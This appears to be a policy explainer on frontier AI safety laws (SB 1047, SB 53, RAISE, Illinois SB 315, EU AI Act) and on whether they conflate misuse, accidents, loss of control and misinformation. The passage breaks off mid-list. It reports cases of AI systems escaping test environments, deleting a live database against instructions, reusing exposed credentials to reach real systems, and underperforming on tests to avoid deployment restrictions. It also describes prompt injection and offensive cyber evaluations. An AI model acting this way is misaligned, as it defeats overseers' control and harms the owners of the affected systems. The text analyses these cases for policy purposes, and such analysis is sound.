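# Do AI safety laws fit the risks? Misuse, accidents and misinformation across model development and deployment

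## The laws, the companies they cover and the charge of conflation

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, the European Union has comparable rules in its AI Act, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. The American laws target catastrophic harm, meaning events that kill or injure dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars of property. They mostly require companies to publish a plan for preventing such events and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

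Critics argue that these laws fit the risks badly because they treat different dangers alike and regulate how a model is built, even though the harm comes from how people use it. Whether the critics are right depends in large part on who controls the model at each stage.

### From training to use

A company, the developer, first trains a model by running very large quantities of text and other data through specialised chips. This process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Laws usually identify frontier models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in this process. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens this to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The three state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Some developers own their chips, while others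 rent them from a cloud company, which can then also see some of the training activity.

Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. The developer's staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as writing attack software or giving useful help with a pathogen, and train it to refuse certain requests. Outsiders sometimes test models too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

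Developers can also use a model inside the company before anyone else has it, which is called internal deployment. No customers are involved, but the model may already be acting on real computer systems. When a federal bill was announced in July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, pointed to an incident that same week in which an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

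A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets it watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, and its safeguards may not last long. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

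After a model is released, organisations called deployers use it in a product, service or decision. A hospital or bank, for example, chooses the task, supplies the data and decides how closely a person checks the output. Some companies also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on specialised material, and a large enough modification can make them developers too. Users are at the end of the chain, and nearly all of them want help with something ordinary.

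Knowledge and control are therefore split among the developer, the deployer and the user. The developer knows the training data and has worked with the model without its safeguards. The deployer knows the model's task, such as sorting job applications or summarising patients' notes, which the developer may never learn. The user knows what the answer is for. If a law places a duty on the wrong party, that party has to manage a risk it cannot see.

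### The laws and where they stand

The dispute began with SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the costliest models to write and follow a safety protocol, take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm, and keep the ability to shut down models within their control (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*). It also called for annual outside audits and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Later amendments softened the bill. According to Brookings, the final version allowed California's attorney general to sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent, a change that Anthropic had requested.

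The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. Much of the act concerns particular uses of AI, but a separate part covers general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail the act leaves out.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also commissioned a study from a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offered principles for governing both the development and the deployment of frontier models, but endorsed no particular bill. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, drew on the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.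 SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report on new models and critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. It drops the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and compulsory audit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as requiring disclosure rather than restricting what models can do. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, though National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later.

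New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and it too requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its main addition, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028.

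Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a law firm's comparison, finds that the three states' laws follow the same template, with virtually identical definitions of catastrophic risk. An objection that succeeds against one law will mostly succeed against the others. All three reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties apply to only a handful of companies. The laws place no duties on a hospital that buys access to a model or a start-up that builds an app on top of one.

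Congress has enacted nothing comparable, and so far the federal measures are voluntary or unfinished:

- On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may submit frontier models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration had considered making the reviews mandatory and dropped the idea.
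- Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined safety duties for large developers with a three-year preemption, or displacement, of state laws on AI development.
- In July they introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes published frameworks and annual audits for large developers, and continuing outside assessment for the very largest. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also preempt state rules on the same subjects.
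- In September Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a government power to block unsafe releases, according to Reuters reporting that Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises. They had published no text.
- On 19 November three House members released an outline of their own, under the heading *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

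### When grouping becomes conflation

Every law groups different cases together. A fire code requires sprinklers whether a fire would start from arson or from bad wiring, and nobody considers this a conflation. In either case, the building's owner is the right person to act, the time to act is before the fire, an inspector looks for the same evidence, and the same sprinklers put out the fire. Criminal law separates the arsonist from the careless electrician because it assigns blame, which depends on intent.

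Conflation here means giving risks the same legal treatment when they differ in ways that should change it. Judging by the fire code, grouping risks is justified when they share four things: the actor best placed to act, the point at which to intervene, the evidence that would show a problem, and the remedy. If they differ on any of these, a single rule will probably handle one of the risks badly. It may burden people who can do nothing useful, or reassure the public about a danger it does not affect.

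The test applies to each duty separately, not to a whole statute. One rule is enough for guarding a model's weights against theft. The thief might be a terrorist group or a commercial rival, with very different harms to follow, but in either case only the holder of the weights can secure them, and it has to do so beforehand. A duty to test a model before release suits some risks better than others. A developer can learn a lot from such a test about whether a model would help with biological weapons, because the worry is about the information the model contains and will provide. The developer would learn far less about the damage from a false story about a local election, which depends on who publishes the story, when, and to whom. A law that relied on the same pre-release test for both risks would conflate them, even if its duty to guard the weights were sound.

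It also follows that a difference between two risks is not enough to prove conflation. A bioweapon and a runaway software agent will always differ in some way, so critics have to show that the difference affects who should do what, and when.

### Four separate charges

People who say that AI safety laws conflate things usually have one of four complaints in mind. The complaints are logically independent, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

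One complaint is that the laws lump different harms together. The state laws define catastrophic risk to include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a model that carries out a serious crime without human supervision, and a model that escapes its developer's control. One safety framework therefore has to deal with both deliberate weapon-making and an escape that nobody may have intended. Kohler and Klaus report that opponents of SB 1047 made a related complaint, that the bill did nothing about more realistic, near-term problems such as disinformation, discrimination and job displacement. Their objection was that the bill covered too few kinds of harm, which does not support the claim that the laws mix too many.

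Others object that the laws regulate models when safety depends on how models are used. A model that drafts a school newsletter can also draft a fraudulent email, and on this view the rules should target the fraud. Brookings treats the choice between regulating development and regulating applications as a genuine disagreement over SB 1047, unlike several claims that misread the bill. Critics who made a popular version of the objection also misread it when they said developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could end in catastrophe. The draft at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty, and the final bill required only reasonable care. Some supporters of regulation reject the choice between development and use. Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge wants binding rules during development, before deployment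 and once a model is in wide use (quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*).

A critic can accept that models need their own rules and still object that the laws confuse development with deployment, leaving it unclear which step triggers a duty and who owes it. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53 as centred on the development stage, in contrast to approaches aimed at downstream deployment. Yet one of the law's main duties, the transparency report, falls due when a developer deploys a model. Internal use of a model does not clearly belong to either category. The classification could decide whether a state law survives federal preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the federal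 draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model while sparing laws on use and deployment.

Critics' remaining complaint is that the laws choose their targets using poor proxies for risk. Lawmakers cannot measure danger directly, so they rely on measures such as training compute, cost or company revenue. The Carnegie Endowment's review of state bills (2025) reports the argument that, unless regulators could update SB 1047's threshold with other measures, it might come to cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities more efficiently. A second Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), on regulating frontier developers as entities, also raises the problem of triggers going out of date. It proposes regulating the large companies themselves, much as financial regulators supervise banks and insurers. Company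 size is also a proxy, but it may well stay useful for longer.

### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) states two of these complaints plainly in his message to the California Senate vetoing SB 1047. The message remains the best-known statement of the case against the bill.

Newsom wrote that the key issue was whether the threshold for regulation should rest on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of them. He warned that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. This was a forecast, and he gave no example of such a model, although he faulted the bill for lacking an empirical basis.

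Newsom also objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He complained that it held "even the most basic functions" to strict requirements whenever "a large system deploys it". The wording is odd, because it is companies that deploy systems. The bill also placed its duties on model developers, auditors and the operators of computing clusters, not on functions. A shop that used a covered model to answer questions about opening hours would not have had to write a safety protocol. Newsom's complaint is accurate only in the sense that the model's developer would have had to put it through a safety process, whatever the shop used it for.

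Newsom wanted the law to consider high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. These are good markers for harms such as a wrong diagnosis, an unfair loan refusal or a leaked file, but poor markers for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen may be at home, with no sensitive data and no institution making a decision, so a law based on these markers would not cover that conversation. Newsom's criticism is fair if the aim is to govern AI in hospitals and banks, but not if the aim is to stop mass-casualty misuse, which suggests that his message conflated two kinds of risk.

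Newsom did not accuse SB 1047 of lumping harms together, and he came nearest to doing so when he praised other legislation. He said lawmakers had addressed current risks that year, including misinformation and deepfakes, online privacy, critical infrastructure and workforce disruption, and that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. His praise implies that each problem should ideally have its own law. Supporters of SB 1047 could agree with much of that, since they had argued all along that other bills could tackle other risks.

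Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for proactive guardrails and severe consequences for bad actors. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on a compute threshold and company revenue and takes no more account of the setting in which a model operates than SB 1047 did. The biggest change was in the duties, which were reduced from reasonable care, audits and shutdown capability to publishing and reporting. Either the *California Report* changed his mind about what the law should target, or he had cared less about the target than about the burden on companies. The second seems more likely, though nothing in his veto message settles it.

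### Objections that pull apart

The veto message says SB 1047 covered too little, because it would miss dangerous small models, and too much, because it reached basic functions. Both criticisms can be right, since a law that relies on a bad proxy for risk can miss dangerous systems and also cover harmless ones. But fixing the first error would mean broadening the law and fixing the second would mean narrowing it, and the people who press these two objections want those opposite changes.

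Industry critics called the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the June 2026 draft too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws, takes a position in between, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

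The conflict is sharpest over which harms to include. Critics who want frontier laws to deal with disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs are asking for a single statute to cover more kinds of harm, which is what critics of lumping object to. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more risks, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, than any current US state law. That breadth largely protects them from the complaint that they leave out everyday harms, but it also makes them more open to the objection that different harms need different rules.

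## How misuse, accidents, loss of control and misinformation differ

The usual names for AI harms describe different kinds of things. Misuse and accidents are causes of harm, misinformation is a kind of content, whatever its cause, and loss of control is a situation in which nobody can readily stop a system. One event can fit several of these labels, so there is often no point in arguing over which is correct.

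### What each term covers

Misuse is harm that someone intentionally causes with AI, such as when a fraudster clones a manager's voice to obtain a bank transfer. An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by an AI system's failure or by misplaced reliance on it. If a clerk copies a chatbot's wrong figure into an invoice, that is an accident, even if the clerk was careless.

Analysts already divided AI risks into misuse and accidents when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. They objected that the two existing categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. The remedies then act on one party, by deterring the criminal or making the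 engineer more careful. Their example of a structural risk is Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising. On one prominent and still disputed view, this helped bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. In a situation like that, changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the risk.

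An apparent accident can also have structural causes. Investigators of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

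*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a more recent official review to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides the risks in a similar way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking, come from the wide adoption of AI. They overlap only partly with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risks, because a structural risk can arise from competition among a handful of governments. Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories can overlap and don't cover every risk.

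Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction and limit the term to systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In ordinary usage, it covers any model that acts against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. An agent that keeps running for ten minutes after being told to stop would meet the ordinary definition but fall far short of the stricter one. Loss of control in the stricter sense requires a system that can undermine oversight, tends to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, and they reported that experts disagreed widely about whether systems would ever acquire them.

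Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether someone spreads it deliberately or a system produces it by mistake. The international report sorts risks by cause and has no separate heading for misinformation, so deliberate manipulation comes under malicious use and fabricated answers come under malfunctions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks by what they damage and gives "information integrity" its own category. Both approaches are reasonable, because sorting by cause helps to identify who could have acted differently, while sorting by damage helps to measure the extent of the harm.

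### How the risks compare

The table below gives rough judgements about typical cases. Misuse has two rows because biological and cyber attacks have little in common beyond the attacker's intent.

| Risk | Does anyone intend harm? | Who can best prevent it | Severity | Reversible? | Speed | Visible before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Yes | Developers, DNA suppliers, health agencies | Possibly mass casualties | No | Slow to prepare, fast to spread | Partly: most tests measure knowledge, not laboratory success |
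| Cyber misuse | Yes | Developers, owners of the target networks | From petty theft to failed infrastructure | Systems usually, stolen data never | Hours or days | Largely |
| Accident | No | Developers for errors, deployers for reliance | Mostly local, sometimes fatal | Often | Seconds when an agent acts alone | Partly: some failures appear only in use |
| Loss of control | No person does | Developers | Disputed, possibly extreme | With difficulty or not at all | Unknown | Uncertain: models can recognise tests |
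| Misinformation | Sometimes | Platforms for campaigns, developers and deployers for errors | Usually small per item, larger in total | Partly, by correction | Hours | Hardly: the harm depends on the audience |
| Structural risk | No | Governments and industries acting together | Broad | Slowly | Years | Hardly |

Frontier laws depend on what a developer can learn about a model before release. Testing for cyber ability is the clearest success. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a forthcoming model, Astra, after safety testing showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI itself wrote more cautiously that it could not rule out the critical level. Either way, the company had a reason to act before any customer used the model.

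Other risks are harder to detect in advance. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model's reliance on outdated information may come to light only when people use it. Loss of control is also hard to test for, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on deployment. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than for a bridge or a drug.

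Speed and reversibility vary so much within each category that the World Internet Conference sets priorities by situation rather than by category. It considers how urgent a particular harm is and how far the consequences could reach, so two risks in the same area can receive different priorities. Fast reporting and a frozen payment are the right response when fraudsters use a cloned voice to trick a family. If they use one to get into a power company's control room, the damage may be beyond repair by the time anyone reports it.

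### Marginal risk

Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the difference between the harm expected with a model available and the harm expected without it. A model that can help with a harmful task may add little marginal risk if people can already do the task without AI. For example, someone who wants to write a threatening letter doesn't need a model to do it.

Suppose 100 criminal groups try to break into hospital networks in a year, and 20 succeed with existing tools. If 23 succeed once a new model is available, the marginal risk is three break-ins, not 23. Hospitals may also use the model to find and fix flaws in their networks. If successful break-ins then fall to 18, the model has reduced the risk, even though some of those 18 attackers used it.

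Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were concerned with open-weight models, and wanted critics and defenders of open release to compare those models with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who attacks whom and by what means. "AI helps hackers" is too vague, whereas "a criminal group uses an open model to find unpatched flaws in hospital software" gives an analyst something to measure.
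2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens with tools that attackers have.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as software updates, security monitoring and the police.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given those tools and defences. The best evidence comes from a comparison between people who have the model and similar people who don't.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including by using the same model.
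6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that others can see where they disagree.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the steps to the automated discovery of software flaws and concluded that open models added little risk, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They found a larger marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, where open image models had made abuse much easier and defences were poor. In later survey evidence in the international report, 2.2 per cent of more than 16,000 respondents in ten countries said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent.

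The procedure can mislead if a developer compares each new model only with the one before it, because every release can look harmless while the total risk rises. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline from before such models existed avoids this problem, but it does not account for the earlier models already in circulation, which would remain available even if the latest one were withheld.

### Cyber misuse

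The 2024 conclusion about cyber risk was based on models that were poor at hacking by present standards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has an exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model needs 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network. No model had finished it until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. According to AISI, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

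A much harder test followed eight months later. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it. The security firm SpecterOps helped and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

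The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether a model could escape notice. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned, although they had no login credentials. The task was harder in other ways, because the models had no internet access and the network was smaller than most real ones, which left fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

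GPT-6 Astra was less successful in a separate test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and, oddly, 39 per cent of the hard ones, but solved none in the top, "Elite" class. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on between 14 and 17 per cent at the three lower levels.

These tests supply part of the fourth of the six steps. They establish that a model can carry out an attack, which is necessary for a large marginal risk, but they include no comparison group of human attackers using ordinary tools. They also do not show how the version on sale behaves. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests where users try to get round its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy result is a better guide to what attackers could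 do with stolen weights, or with an open-weight model of the same ability. Open models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 cyber evaluations. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

Real attacks provide a rough version of the missing comparison. In early November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, which he attributed to old flaws that AI can find at scale, not to new forms of attack. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of those flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It explained that attackers were combining freely available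 hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain.

The AI adds little marginal risk to any single attack, since a competent criminal could have carried it out by hand, but it may add a great deal over a year, because competent criminals are scarce and their time is expensive. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes a similar distinction, predicting that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without changing their goals. This evidence makes the 2024 conclusion about open models hard to maintain. Attackers now use cheap open models, and as these improve, attackers have less need for closed models,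 whose developers can cut off access.

### Biological misuse

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet and mid-2025 AI models, while the control group had only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

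The AI made no significant difference to the main result. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the others, only a handful of people in each group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, a gap just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help). The trial is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

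Written tests had suggested more cause for alarm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They also cite a comparison in which models without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies of that kind had found small effects or none. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice. The laboratory trial suggests that a high score on written questions may overstate the danger, because a novice also has to handle materials, keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong.

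The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Newer systems can operate specialised biological software and laboratory equipment for a user, which may remove some of the obstacles that defeated the novices. In an April 2026 statement cited by the World Internet Conference, experts warned that better AI performance on tasks such as designing pathogens was reducing the expertise that biological misuse requires. This is a judgement about a trend, and only a new trial with current models could provide a measurement. Such trials are slow, expensive and legally awkward, so evidence about biological risk will probably continue to lag a generation behind the latest models.

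Besides the developers of general chatbots, companies that make DNA to order can help prevent this harm by screening what customers ask for, and health agencies can help by watching for unusual outbreaks. Safeguards are weaker for specialised biological tools. Bengio and colleagues describe one survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any safeguards, and another in which researchers judged that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Most of that 23 per cent were fully open source. These tools may be examples of the small but dangerous models that Newsom's veto message mentioned without naming any.

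### Influence campaigns

Both AI and people can write persuasive propaganda. In one experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points, while real propaganda from covert campaigns raised it by 23. In another, with 25,982 participants, AI-written messages on policy issues shifted opinion by about nine points and human-written ones by about eight. Conversation may be more persuasive than static text. AI systems that argued with 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories reduced their belief by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. This result also shows that AI's ability to persuade can be used for good.

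Bengio and colleagues, who collect these studies, find much less evidence of an effect outside the laboratory. Participants in an experiment read what they are given, but a propagandist has to find readers, and reaching them often costs more than writing the message. Those readers also hear from the propagandist's rivals, friends and newspapers. When AI companies have investigated influence operations that used their models, they have found little sign that people shared the content widely, and only about 1 per cent of the posts that social media services flag as misleading are AI-generated. So far, the marginal risk lies mainly in cheaper production, which does little for a campaign that cannot find readers.

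OpenAI's account of two campaigns in October 2026 slightly complicates this picture. The company had banned the accounts of Russian and Iranian operators who combined ChatGPT with older methods, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

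The more successful parts of both campaigns relied on an institution or a byline that readers might trust. Official denials and published articles are evidence that the campaigns reached people, but not that they changed anyone's beliefs. OpenAI could close the accounts because it could see how the operators were using its service, but it could not have predicted the fake research centre by testing the model before release. An editor checking whether a contributor existed would have been as useful as any safeguard in the model.

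### Accidents: the model's error and the deployer's reliance

Accidents often involve both a wrong output and a decision to rely on it. To separate the two, it helps to ask whether the harm would have happened if the system had worked correctly, and whether it would have happened if the users had taken the precautions the task called for. The answer to both questions is frequently no, which means that either those responsible for the system or those using it could have prevented the harm.

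Lawyers have submitted briefs citing court cases that an AI system had invented. The invention is the model's error, but the lawyer's reliance on it is the larger failure, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and has a professional duty to do so. If an airline's chatbot invents a discount for bereaved passengers, however, the customer has no better source to check than the airline, which chose to let a chatbot answer. Bengio and colleagues list both kinds of case under hallucination, the usual term for fabricated output, because the technical fault is the same.

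An incident at the coding platform Replit in July 2025 involved both a model failure and a deployment failure. An AI agent deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. Disobeying that clear instruction was a model failure, but the agent could do the damage only because it had access to the live data. According to the World Internet Conference, the platform then hurried to introduce safeguards, including separating the development database from the live one. This separation protects live data even if a future model also disobeys instructions.

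Developers can be careless too. In July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents in which its models reached and affected outside systems during cybersecurity tests because the company had misconfigured the test environments. A month later OpenAI published an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a model affected real infrastructure. Anthropic's incidents resulted mostly from the faulty setup, while in OpenAI's a model also circumvented controls. Neither case had an outside deployer, so a rule covering only how customers use a model would not have applied to either.

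Nobody has a reliable count of AI accidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards in a database. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. The database mixes deepfake fraud with disputes over automated decisions, and more press attention will raise the total even if nothing else changes. It also leaves out failures that a company notices and quietly fixes.

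### Hard cases

Suppose a company asks an agent to compile a report on its suppliers. The agent lacks access to a file, finds another firm's password in a public document, and uses it to log in. Nobody intended an intrusion, so this is not misuse. It fits the definition of an accident, although the word suggests a breakdown, and the agent competently did something it was never supposed to do. If its operator can stop it with one command, the event is not loss of control, even in the looser sense. If the agent has hidden what it did, the looser sense begins to apply.

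Similar incidents happened in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, though those models were taking security tests rather than compiling reports on suppliers. Changing the exposed password would have kept out a criminal, a criminal's AI and a helpful agent with poor judgement, so the label makes no difference to the firm. It matters a lot to the developer, because a filter that looks for malicious requests would not flag a request for a supplier report.

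A false medical answer is a simpler case. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. A patient who takes the wrong dose after reading such an answer has suffered an accident, and the answer is also misinformation. Calling it misinformation isn't useful here, because most remedies for misinformation, such as removing posts, labelling fakes or exposing the people behind a campaign, are designed for falsehoods that circulate in public, and this one appeared once, in a private conversation. The developer can reduce the error rate, and a hospital that offers the chatbot can have a clinician review what it tells patients. A patient using a general-purpose chatbot at home has only the first of these protections.

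If someone later copies the same answer into a thousand posts to discredit a vaccine, the case becomes misuse even though the text is unchanged. Platforms can then act, but the developer of the original model can do very little.

Attackers can also exploit a system's unreliability. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them follows the attacker instead of its user. This counts as misuse because the attacker acts deliberately. But the user asked for nothing wrong and the attacker may have no account with the developer, so refusing bad requests and banning bad customers won't help. Making the model harder to mislead and limiting what the agent can access do help, and both are also standard precautions against accidents.

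Intent matters when deciding whom to punish, but it is a poor guide to who should act to prevent harm. Biological misuse and loss of control differ completely in intent, yet in both cases much of the early work falls to the developer, who has to find out what the model can do before others get access to it.

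## Which harms the laws cover, and whether they lump them together

Nearly every duty in a frontier AI law depends on how that law defines harm. Developers must plan for, assess and report the harms that fit the definition, and they have few duties concerning other harms. The American definitions are narrow and leave out misinformation, bias and almost all accidents, so critics are wrong to say that these laws treat every AI danger alike. The European rules cover much more, so the criticism is stronger there.

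### Critical harm in SB 1047

SB 1047 dealt with "critical harm" that a covered model caused or materially enabled. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), to give the bill its full name, listed four kinds:

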